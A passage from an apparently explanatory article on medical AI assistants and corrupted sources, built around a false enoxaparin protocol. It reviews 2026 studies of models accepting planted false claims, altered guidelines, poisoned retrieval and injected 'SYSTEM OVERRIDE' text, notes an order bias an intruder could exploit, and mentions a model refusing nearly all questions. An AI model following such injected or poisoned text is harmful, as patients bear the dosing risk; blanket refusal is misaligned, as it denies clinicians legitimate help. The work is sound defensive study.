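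If the hospital gives a reason, such as a specialist's plan that includes blood tests, the assistant should accept that it may have lacked a local fact. It can state any remaining concern once and then help. Askell and colleagues expressly allow Claude to comply with a request while honestly expressing disagreement.

The published rules are least helpful when the hospital confirms the dose without giving a reason. Anthropic wants Claude to respect operators' reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification, but a dose 4.5 times the labeled one for this patient is hardly a product decision, and the ban on endangering health has no exception for instructions an operator has confirmed. OpenAI's preference for warning people and then letting them decide is easiest to defend when they bear the consequences, as in one of its examples, where a user may regret sending an angry email.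 Here the hospital decides, but the patient bears the risk and may not know that anyone raised a doubt.

At a minimum, the assistant should keep telling the clinician that the conflict with the label is unexplained, because a bare confirmation is not evidence about the drug. Neither company's published rules settle whether the assistant should also calculate the 97.5 mg injection for her, which is a question about refusing to act, or whom else it should tell in this case. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to assume that the operator is not following the conversation, so the hospital may never learn of the conflict unless the clinician reports it or the hospital has given the assistant a way to report it.

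## How readily current models accept false medical sources

An assistant can warn a clinician about the false enoxaparin protocol only if it doubts the dose. In 2026, three research teams tested how often models accept false medical text. They planted it in hospital notes, trial reports and exam questions, and models accepted a good deal of it in all three. Each team measured acceptance differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

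### The correct-to-wrong rate

If a model reads a false protocol and then gives a wrong dose, the protocol may be to blame, or the model may never have known the right dose. To separate these cases, researchers ask every question twice, once alone and once with the misleading text. They then look only at the questions that the model got right alone:

correct-to-wrong rate = questions right alone but wrong with the misleading source ÷ all questions right alone

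Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right alone, and the false text turns 20 of those 80 answers wrong. The rate at which right answers become wrong is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. If the same text also turns 5 of the model's 20 wrong answers right, accuracy falls only from 80% to 65%, a 15-point drop that understates how many right answers were lost.

A high rate could also mean that any extra text distracts the model. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a benchmark, MIST, that can detect this. It presents each question in four versions: with no added text, text that points to a wrong answer, text that points to the right one, and irrelevant text. If the irrelevant text does little harm, the false content probably misled the model.

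The rate has two limitations. A model that ignored every document would score a perfect 0% but be useless for questions about a patient's chart. The rate also excludes every question the model can't answer alone, which are the questions where a clinician needs retrieval most.

### False advice in discharge notes

Omar, Sorin and colleagues published their study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, according to a Lancet commentary that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted as *Large language models and misinformation*. Some accounts give smaller numbers, such as the nine models and more than a million prompts in *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution.

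The trade site HealthManagement describes the study's design in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, the summaries that hospitals write when patients leave. The team also collected 140 examples of health misinformation from social media and used short fictional cases that physicians had checked. The basic prompt included an instruction to look for incorrect or fabricated medical information.

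The tested models accepted about 32% of the false claims. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. Several models accepted an altered note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that what matters for these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written", according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). He may be right, but the gap between notes and posts doesn't prove it, because they seem to have contained different claims. Physicians made up the advice in the notes, so the models' training data is unlikely to have included corrections of it. The myths from Reddit, such as the benefits of rectal garlic, were already circulating, and some had probably been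 corrected. A better test would put the same claim in both a note and a post.

The wording of the prompt had a smaller effect. When the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed the advice, acceptance rose from 32% to 35%, according to Science-Based Medicine. A warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences raised it to 34%. But telling the model that many people supported the advice cut acceptance to about one in eight.

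The differences between models were much larger. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Google's small Gemma-3-4b-it accepted almost 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Models with extra training on medical text did worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

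A model had to accept or reject each claim, so it couldn't express partial doubt. The acceptance rate also includes claims that a model would have believed wherever it read them, which is likely for some of the more obscure false advice, so it doesn't measure how often models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are outdated, so the percentages are weak evidence about the products that hospitals use now.

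### Trials of hammers and mustard gas

The false advice in a discharge note came without evidence. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a false claim comes with trial data. The researchers started with 203 questions that experts had already answered in Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, and the model receives reports of the relevant trials. The researchers then replaced the treatment in both the question and the reports with something else, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The resulting 809 cases make up the MedCounterFact dataset.

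They used four kinds of replacement:

- a nonsense word, such as "blirbex", which no model could know anything about
- a real treatment for some other condition, such as insulin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

Models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". The last option let them avoid endorsing weak or unreliable evidence. In separate runs, the researchers withheld the trial reports, told the model to be skeptical, or told it to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer. They also repeated the test with free-text answers to check whether the multiple-choice format had caused the results.

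The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Llama 4 Maverick, two versions of OLMo 3, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model built on Qwen2.5. Several were small or old even when the study appeared in January 2026, and Google and the makers of Qwen have since released newer generations of their models.

Without the trial reports, models chose "uncertain" fairly often. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, and it made little difference whether the treatment had been replaced with a nonsense word or a nerve agent. The skeptical prompt included an instruction to prefer "uncertain" if the evidence looked implausible, but each model's average use of "uncertain" was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments. The clinician prompt made no difference. The researchers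 found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers. However, GPT-5-mini, which they had used to rewrite the trials, had refused to write three of the poison cases.

Mo and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt in the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When the reports were present, up to 80% of the answers about poisons contained no hint that anything was wrong. In other cases, the reasoning mentioned the oddity but then explained it away. One model suggested that a "SIM card" might be "a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material. HuatuoGPT was given material in which "liver transplantation" had replaced plasma exchange, the original treatment. The material said that patients had improved with the transplantation and relapsed within a week or so of stopping it, but the model did not point out that a liver transplant cannot be stopped.

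Qwen2.5 wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)" when explaining a trial of hammers for children's ear infections. This was a good inference, since ibuprofen fits the trial, but the response didn't mention that the report was garbled. It answered "higher", with the single reservation that the trial had not directly compared the treatment with a placebo. That reservation was wrong, because the report gave the results for both groups.

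To see how Qwen2.5 represents such a word, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from everyday objects using the model's internal activity. They applied it to "toaster" each time the word appeared in an altered trial. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled the toaster a treatment. This shift didn't occur when the word was scattered through random sentences from trial reports. The test covered only one word in one small model, but it suggests that a consistent false document can override a model's existing representation of a familiar object.

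Not all of this behavior is wrong. A nonsense word looks just like the name of a drug approved after the model's training, so a model that follows the trial is using retrieval as intended. Unrelated drugs also sometimes work. Even for the hammer, "higher" accurately summarizes what the altered report claims about pain relief, and Mo and colleagues don't argue that models should reject all such evidence. But models clearly failed when they didn't mention that a treatment was an object or a poison, even when they could answer in free text, because a clinician who asked for a summary of the evidence would want to know that.

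### One false sentence in an exam question

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses plausible false claims. Its 10,932 multiple-choice questions come from five existing collections, including medical licensing exams. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, wrote a sentence supporting each answer option, which was true for the right option and false for the others.

The claims' supposed sources also varied. Some sentences quoted an authority, such as a vascular protocol that "mandates" clot removal for pain in the upper right abdomen after surgery. Others reported a patient's or relative's belief, for instance a father's claim that a recent vaccination exempts the family from preventive antibiotics. The rest stated the claim without a source.

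Each model answered every question three times: with nothing added, with one false sentence, and with the sentences for all the options together. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. Their "attack success rate" is the correct-to-wrong rate. For models tested at two effort levels, the table shows the higher level.

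| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with one false claim | Correct-to-wrong, one false claim | Correct-to-wrong, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% | 8.0% |
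| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 41.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| Mean of all 11 configurations | 71.1% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 18.7% |

A single false sentence made models wrongly answer about half of the questions they would otherwise have got right. In most of these cases, the model switched to the option that the false sentence supported, so the extra text wasn't merely confusing the model.

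With all the claims together, mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no claims. Of the originally correct answers, 18.7% still became wrong, but the average barely changed because the true sentence helped models correct other answers. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 85.0%. Stronger models seem fairly good at choosing between competing claims, but much worse at rejecting a false claim presented alone.

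Models with more medical knowledge weren't always more resistant to false text. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate without the added text but had one of the worst correct-to-wrong rates. More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 39.6% to 36.1% but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 37.5% to 54.0%. A warning that the added text might be false lowered the rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models that received it, a modest improvement similar to that from Mo and colleagues' skeptical prompt.

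Claims attributed to an authority misled models most often, at 69.5%, but plain statements were close behind at 65.2%. Claims attributed to patients misled them only 18.5% of the time. Attribution to an authority raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 84.6% to 94.1%, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were misled less often by claims from an authority than by plain statements. A senior clinician's endorsement also had only a small effect in Omar and colleagues' study. Together, these results suggest that a confident medical statement misleads models almost as often without an official label as with one.

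The correct-to-wrong rate also depended on the kind of falsehood. It was 64.1% for invented exceptions, such as a contraindication that doesn't exist, 60.9% for false numerical thresholds, and 20.9% for irrelevant details that looked important. A false rule about when to reduce an enoxaparin dose would be one of the two more dangerous kinds.

### How much harm the wrong answers could do

Because a wrong exam answer is not necessarily dangerous, Zhou and colleagues asked 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to review 89 answers for potential harm. The answers came from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each given after one false claim. In 34 of them (38.2%), the model chose the wrong answer, relied on the false claim and gave advice that could have caused serious harm if followed. Another 41 were wrong with low or moderate potential for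 harm. The model chose the right answer and rejected the claim in only five.

The 38.2% is the share of the 89 reviewed answers that could do serious harm. It can't be applied to all answers because the sample contained unusually many failures. At least 75 of the 89 (84%) were wrong, while the same three models were wrong between 47% and 70% of the time on the full benchmark after one false claim. The sample is better evidence of how bad the wrong answers are, and 34 of those 75 (45%) were potentially serious.

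When two reviewers disagreed about an answer's severity, the researchers used the more severe rating. If they had required both reviewers to judge an answer a worst case, the share of worst-case answers would have fallen to 20.2%.

The same panel also judged the added claim clearly false in 65 of 89 cases and thought the official answer was still the best one in 75. Some models that "failed" may therefore have given a defensible answer, which probably inflates the correct-to-wrong rate a little. This doesn't explain the harm, because the share of worst cases was higher among the clearly false claims, at 29 of 65.

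### What an exam can show about a hospital

In an exam question, the facts about the patient are true because the examiner says so. A model that has learned this convention may treat a sentence added to the question as one more fact, or even as a hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) found some support for this in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They compared two kinds of false sentence on 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions. One gave made-up medical evidence for a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct.

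GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the bare assertion but only 21% of the time after the evidence, and two open models showed the same pattern. The assertion gives no medical reason to change an answer, so a model that follows it may be treating it as something like a leaked answer key. When the assertion came from a patient, who would be unlikely to have the key, it moved GPT-5.4 by only 4 points. If this explanation is right, exam-style tests overstate how easily models would be misled at work.

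But hospital charts are full of bare assertions, such as diagnoses copied from older notes. Linzmayer and Elhadad also found that, on a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible answers didn't mention the assertion, and 61% of those answers adopted the false option. A clinician who read such an answer would have no way to know where the false option came from.

There are other reasons to think real use is safer than these tests. The researchers gave models a false source every time, while most hospital documents are sound. The multiple-choice formats also kept models from giving the most useful reply, which is an answer that also names the doubtful source. And a good search often returns several documents, at least one of them correct. MedMisBench's runs with all the claims together are closer to that situation, and in those runs GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had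 correct-to-wrong rates below 10%.

That reassurance doesn't apply to a hospital's own protocols. For the enoxaparin question, the assistant may retrieve a single document with an official title and a false number, and nothing that contradicts it. This resembles the runs with a single false claim, especially those that presented the claim as coming from an authority, where even GPT-5.4 lost 47.1% of its correct answers. Also, no one in these studies adjusted a false claim until a particular model accepted it, as a determined intruder could.

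Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were current at the time. By December 2026, their makers' strongest public models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. These newer models may resist false sources better, but the older results aren't firm evidence that they do. Larger models did better in Omar and colleagues' study, but in MedCounterFact the 405-billion-parameter Llama was about as insensitive as the 8-billion one, and in MedMisBench the most accurate model was among the easiest to mislead.

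All three studies also tested claims that a model could, at least in principle, recognize as false from its own knowledge. No model can give a patient's creatinine correctly without the chart, so a correct-to-wrong rate would never include a mistyped value, however often the model repeated the error.

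## When suspicion is justified and what it should change

Most documents a hospital assistant reads are sound, so it has to decide which ones to doubt and be right often enough to be worth a clinician's time.

A sign of corruption is good evidence if it is much more common in corrupted sources than in sound ones. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of corrupted sources with the sign ÷ share of sound sources with the sign

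Suppose 40% of corrupted protocols lack a version number, but so do 20% of sound ones. A missing version number is then only twice as likely in a corrupted protocol, so it is weak evidence of corruption. If another sign appears in 10% of corrupted protocols and in one sound protocol in 10,000, it is 1,000 times as likely in a corrupted one. An assistant will rarely see that sign, but should take it very seriously when it does.

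### Telling a real guideline from an altered one

A test by Gorenshtein and colleagues shows which alterations to medical guidelines are hardest for models to notice. The researchers prepared 500 fictional emergency and inpatient cases, each with a short excerpt from a real guideline and a copy with a single change. Each of 21 models read the case, a clinical question and both excerpts, then chose between the excerpts and gave a confidence score and a reason. The models chose correctly in 59.4% of 10,500 choices, about what a model would score if it recognized the altered text in 19% of cases and guessed in the rest.

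| Change to the guideline | Correct choices | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Label marking it as outdated | 93% | 68–100% |
| Invented citation | 66% | 8–100% |
| Instruction to the model | 62% | 12–98% |
| Recommendation reversed | 60% | 50–68% |
| False endorsement | 57% | 48–68% |
| Allergy information removed | 54% | 26–94% |
| Contraindication removed or reversed | 54% | 43–57% |
| Wrong patient group | 54% | 34–86% |
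| Dose changed | 52% | 26–88% |
| Warning removed | 42% | 38–50% |

These figures come from Gorenshtein and colleagues' appendix. The main text gives somewhat different rates for each change, but its counts add up to 12,002 choices instead of 10,500.

The order of the two excerpts affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. Models picked the first excerpt about 73% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of cases when the real guideline came first and in only 36.7% when the altered one did. GPT-4o-Mini picked the first excerpt 96% of the time, so its accuracy was 98.8% with the real guideline first and 7.5% with the altered one first. Some models' answers cited the order as the reason for the choice. Search software usually puts the closest match first, so an intruder could exploit this bias by wording a false protocol to match likely questions.

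The same bias probably explains why models did worse than guessing on removed warnings. They probably saw no difference between the excerpts and took the first one, rather than preferring guidelines without warnings. Eleven of the 21 models, including GPT-4o-Mini, got exactly 24 of the 40 cases wrong. GPT-4o-Mini nearly always took the first excerpt, so the altered guideline probably came first in about 24 cases. The results for contraindications look similar, with 12 models getting exactly 31 of 70 wrong.

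The 93% for outdated versions is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers marked these copies with labels such as "v1.0-archived". One example also carried a note that it was a historical version for reference only, and its medical advice was unchanged. Models can evidently use a label that marks a document as out of date, but an old protocol in a shared folder may have no such label, and an intruder would not add one.

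The test forced a choice, so models couldn't answer that the excerpts agreed or that someone should check them, though sometimes that would have been reasonable. In one case, the question was which scan a stroke patient needed immediately, and the deleted warning was about anticoagulants. GPT-4.1 replied that both excerpts made the same points about imaging and management. It was right about imaging, which was the question, but missed a deletion that could matter before clot-dissolving treatment.

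In another respect, the test was easier than real work, because the models could compare the altered text with the original, which an assistant that retrieves a single protocol can't do. Most of the models were also small or dated by late 2026. The study is therefore better evidence about which changes are hard to notice than about how often a current product would accept a false protocol.

### What each sign is worth

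A source that contradicts settled medical knowledge, such as the usual dose of enoxaparin, gives strong reason for suspicion. The reason is weaker where good doctors could disagree. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that models can correct plainly false medical text from their own knowledge. The team therefore wrote subtler errors that relied on the ambiguity of medical diagnosis, and the five models they tested produced plausible but wrong answers.

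Sound documents can conflict with a model's knowledge too. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers asked models to predict an update to a lymphoma guideline before it came out. The models were only 37% to 40% accurate, although the trial data were already public, so a genuine revision can easily differ from what a model would predict. National guidelines also differ. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, researchers wrote 30 cases in which US imaging advice conflicts with another country's. A model that learned mostly American medicine could wrongly treat a sound French protocol as suspect.

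An internal contradiction is easier to use because the assistant needs no outside knowledge to find it. If a protocol gives 1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours but its worked example for a 65 kg patient comes to 130 mg a day, one of the two must be wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial products that write notes from recorded consultations, two of which recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A contradiction like this is good evidence of an error but poor evidence of tampering, since an intruder who reads the whole document can change both passages to match.

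A missing warning can be very dangerous, but models are bad at noticing that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could find what someone had removed from a document. They did poorly, and did worse when less was missing, so a single line deleted from a guideline may be especially hard to notice. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness when models checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The models rated a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the instructions. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

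The model did better when it first listed the facts established in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best ordinary method with a tolerable false-alarm rate caught 8.3% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of complete ones. One version of the list method caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. An assistant could check a protocol in a similar way by looking for each warning on the drug's label. For enoxaparin, it would look for the reduced dose below a creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min. A brief protocol may leave out minor warnings for good reasons, so a missing warning is stronger grounds for suspicion when it applies to the patient in question.

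Odd version data may only mean that staff are busy. A "superseded" label is nearly conclusive evidence that a document is out of date, but almost no evidence of tampering. A file that changed after its stated approval date is more suspicious. Reassuring version data is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who can edit a document's dose can usually also edit its date and any reliability label.

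Unverifiable citations vary in the same way. The invented references in the guideline study had identifiers beginning "10.9999/fake", yet Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly in only 8% of the cases that included them and praised one citation for increasing transparency. An assistant with a search tool can look up an identifier in seconds. If the paper doesn't exist, someone may have invented it, but a pharmacist may also have mistyped the reference or drafted the protocol with a chatbot. A careful intruder would cite a real paper that doesn't support the dose, and the assistant would have to read the paper to find out.

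Text addressed to the model, such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", is probably the strongest evidence of tampering among these signs. When a source contained such text, DeepSeek Reasoner chose the real guideline in 98% of cases and Mixtral in 12%. But an intruder can disguise the instruction. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks in medicine, warns that a false guideline update or "editor's note" can steer a recommendation. A note to all readers that a new dose replaces the old one is much weaker evidence, since genuine updates contain the same kind of sentence.

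When a document shows several signs of tampering, an assistant can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent. A pharmacist who copies one line of a table and leaves out the next may cause both an altered dose and a missing kidney adjustment, so counting them as separate evidence would exaggerate the case that the protocol was tampered with.

### Why most alarms would be false

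Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose that 1 document in 1,000 is tampered with, and that a detector flags 90% of tampered documents and 5% of the others. Among 100,000 documents, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not tampered | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

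Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged documents, or about 1.8%, are tampered with. A flag raises the probability of tampering about 18-fold, but from a starting point of only 0.1%. Catching every tampered document would raise the 1.8% only to 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 8.3%.

The result is very different for honest mistakes, which are much more common. In the audit that Fox and colleagues describe, 31.3% of 565 notes written by the commercial products had at least one confirmed failure. If the same imaginary detector caught 90% of those notes, about 89% of its alarms would be correct. So when an assistant sees something odd in a chart, it should usually suspect an error and would need much stronger evidence to suspect an intruder.

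Real detectors are often worse than the imaginary one. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, asked 15 open models whether clinical notes contained a medical error. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors but also 92.8% of those without, so its alarms were almost worthless (likelihood ratio 1.02). Qwen 3-32B, which was best at telling a note with an error from its corrected version, had a ratio of about 1.4. The models often quoted the sentence that contained the error but also objected to the corrected sentence, so they were better at finding the important sentence than at judging whether it was right. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did better on the one test set it was given, but it still judged both versions correctly in only 42.3% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

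Linzmayer and Elhadad tested a different kind of detector, a model that reads another model's work and estimates whether something other than the case's evidence influenced the answer. With the false alarm rate held to 1%, it caught 61% to 67% of misled answers when given the reasoning of an open model, OSS-120B. It caught 3% to 20% when given only final answers. If 1 answer in 1,000 were misled, only about 6% of the detector's alarms would be correct, even with access to the reasoning.

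A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if the system responds sensibly to them. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one model checked another's answers against European heart guidelines and sent disputed claims back for correction. Only 45% to 51% of its objections were right, but confirmed errors fell from 284 in the first drafts to 32 in the final answers.

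### When to follow, ignore or check

Whether a 1.8% chance of tampering should change what the assistant does depends on what could go wrong. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient may have a disease, and *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's standard solution. They calculated the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. The doctor should treat only above that probability. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* explains how the model extends to testing, which is worthwhile only in a middle range of probabilities.

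The same reasoning works for a doubtful source. Let p be the chance that it is corrupted, H the harm of following it if it is, L the loss from ignoring it if it is sound, and c the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. The expected losses are:

follow the source: pH

ignore the source: (1 − p)L

check first: c

If no check is available, following is better when pH is less than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

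p < L ÷ (L + H)

Checking is best when c is less than both pH and (1 − p)L, which means p is between c ÷ H and 1 − c ÷ L.

Suppose H is 100, L is 5 and c is 1. If the assistant can't check the source, it should follow it when p is below 5 ÷ 105, or about 4.8%. If it can check, it should do so when p is between 1% and 80%.

| Chance of corruption | Loss if followed | Loss if ignored | Loss if checked | Best choice |
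|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1 | Follow |
| 1.8% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 1 | Check |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 1 | Check |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Ignore |

The flagged document from the previous calculation is in the second row. The alarm is probably false, but the document is still worth checking. If nobody can check it, following it is better on these numbers than ignoring it, although the assistant can still mention its doubt. Discarding every flagged document would do more harm than having no detector, because throwing away 4,995 sound documents would lose 24,975 units, while avoiding 90 bad ones would prevent only 9,000 units of harm.

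Checking is never worthwhile if its burden, c, is above HL ÷ (H + L), which is about 4.8 here. A check that takes a minute may be worthwhile even on fairly weak evidence of tampering, while one that delays urgent treatment by hours may not be worthwhile at all.

Real checks also make mistakes. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how an imperfect test shifts the thresholds for treating tuberculosis. Suppose the check on a medical source catches 90% of corrupted sources and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. With the same H, L and c, checking is worthwhile only when p is between about 1.4% and 25%. The upper limit falls sharply because the check clears one corrupted source in ten, and when p is high, that risk is worse than doing without the source.

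A doubt is useful only if it affects the recommendation. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models misleading documents over several turns of conversation about health, finance and other risky subjects. Of four small models, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the contradictions most often, in 51% of its answers, but it also gave dangerous final recommendations most often, in 67%. Mistral-7B acknowledged them in 12% and gave dangerous recommendations in 18%. These percentages are rough because automated grading overstated the danger by a factor of two to four, but human graders confirmed the main finding, that acknowledging a contradiction didn't make the recommendation safer. When the team told a larger Qwen model it could express uncertainty, it acknowledged contradictions in 92% of its answers instead of 43%, but its dangerous recommendations fell by only 7%.

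### The enoxaparin protocol

The protocol for the 72-year-old woman gives 2.25 times the usual daily dose and does not adjust it for her kidneys. To estimate p, suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the hospital's doses is seriously wrong. Suppose also that half of the wrong doses are at least double the label's dose, but that only 1 in 2,000 sound doses is that high, because of a specialist's plan or a genuine revision. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, which raises the chance that this dose is wrong from 0.1% to about 50%.

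With H at 100, L at 5 and c at 1, the expected loss is 50 from following the protocol, 2.5 from ignoring it and 1 from checking. The assistant should therefore ask for a check. If that is impossible, it should not rely on the protocol's dose.

All of these inputs are invented, but checking is still worthwhile with quite different ones. If 1 in 100 sound doses were this far above the label, p would be only about 5%, still well within the range where checking is worthwhile. L could also be much larger than 5. If specialists had a good reason for the higher dose, ignoring it could leave a dangerous clot undertreated. With L at 50, the threshold for following the protocol when no check is possible rises to 33%, and checking is worthwhile for any p from 1% to 98%.

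The hospital could replace some of the invented numbers with measurements. To estimate p, pharmacists could compare a random sample of protocols with the approved copies and the drug labels, counting both the wrong doses and the unusual but sound ones. This would work better for mistakes than for tampering. If they found no tampering in 1,000 files, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and a single intruder could change it overnight. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for this count, because in the guideline study, models' stated confidence averaged about 0.75 when their answers were right and between 0.65 and 0.68 when they were wrong.

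Estimating H and L would require data on how often patients bleed or develop further clots at each dose, and a judgment about how bad those outcomes are. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries to derive such thresholds from clinicians' intuitive weighing of harms. The threshold for following a source depends only on the ratio of H to L, so clinicians wouldn't need to estimate each harm separately. They could say how many times worse it is to follow a wrong dose than to ignore a right one, which is 20 times in the example.

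The burden of a check includes the pharmacist's time, any delay in treatment, and the attention clinicians lose after too many false alarms. The hospital bears most of that burden, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a wrong dose, so a hospital that considered only the effects on itself would check too little. It would be better for clinicians to agree on H, L and c for each drug class in advance than for the model to invent them during a conversation.

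The calculation so far covers one patient, but a protocol is used for many. If 200 patients will receive doses from the same file, one check could prevent 200 harms, so it is worth doing once p is above 1 ÷ 20,000, or 0.005%. Because that threshold is so low, a hospital should check its high-risk protocols before anything looks suspicious, and again whenever someone edits them. Checking this woman's creatinine protects only her, so with the original numbers it is worth doing only once the chance of an error reaches 1%.

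## Flagging a doubt and hedging an answer

An assistant can look up a drug's label, but it can't weigh a patient, draw blood or ask the pharmacy committee which dose it approved. Someone else has to make those checks, and first has to know that they are needed.

The assistant can flag a source by naming it and stating explicitly that it is doubtful and why. It can also hedge an answer by stating how uncertain the answer is or what condition it depends on. The enoxaparin case calls for both, because the protocol's dose is strange and the right dose also depends on a kidney result close to a cutoff.

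### What a useful flag contains

To act on a flag, a reader needs to know:

- which source is doubtful, down to the file and version
- which claim in it is doubtful, in the source's own words
- what the claim conflicts with, including both figures
- what the assistant relied on instead
- what to do next, and how soon

If the flag leaves out the exact claim in doubt, the reader may distrust the whole protocol, including sound bleeding precautions. If it leaves out what the assistant relied on, she can't tell whether the dose in the answer came from the label, the model's memory or the doubtful file.

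Here is a poor flag for the doctor treating the 72-year-old woman:

> The hospital protocol lists enoxaparin 1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours (97.5 mg per dose). Anticoagulant recommendations may vary between sources, particularly in renal impairment, so this calls for clinical judgment.

All of this is true, but a doctor in a hurry will read "97.5 mg" and order it. She has no way to know that the assistant noticed a problem with this particular dose. A better flag would be:

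> I recommend not using the dose in the hospital's enoxaparin protocol (version 3, shared protocols folder) until pharmacy has checked it. The protocol gives 1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours, or 292.5 mg a day for this patient. The drug's label gives 1 mg/kg every 12 hours (130 mg a day), or 1 mg/kg once a day (65 mg) if creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Hers is about 29, based on a weight of 65 kg and a creatinine of 1.8. Could you confirm both? The first injection is 65 mg on either label regimen, and her clearance determines whether the next is due after 12 or 24 hours.

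The last two sentences help if the clot needs urgent treatment. Both regimens on the label start with the same injection, so the doubt about her kidneys needn't delay it.

Now suppose the woman goes home with the protocol's dose in her discharge instructions, and asks a consumer assistant when her next injection is due. This flag would serve her badly:

> Your regimen exceeds labeled dosing for a CrCl of 29 mL/min, and the source document may have been compromised. Consult your healthcare provider.

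She may not understand the first half, and the second half could frighten her into stopping treatment. She might also take "consult your healthcare provider" to mean her appointment next month. A better version is:

> Before your next injection, call your pharmacist or the ward that discharged you, and read them this line from your instructions: "1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours". That is more than twice the usual daily dose on the drug's official label, and people with weak kidneys may need even less. It could be a mistake, or your doctors may have a reason for it. Please don't work out a new dose or stop treatment on your own, because too little can also be dangerous. If nobody answers before the injection is due, call an urgent care line. If you have bleeding that won't stop, black stools or a sudden severe headache, call emergency services now.

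This version leaves out the clearance and the replacement doses, because the patient can't order a blood test and shouldn't set her own dose. It includes the exact line from the instructions, so the pharmacist hears the exact wording of the claim rather than the patient's memory of it.

An assistant shouldn't assume that an experienced user needs less help. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports that the format of false medical information changed how credible people found it and that experience with technology did not protect them.

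### When to tell the hospital as well

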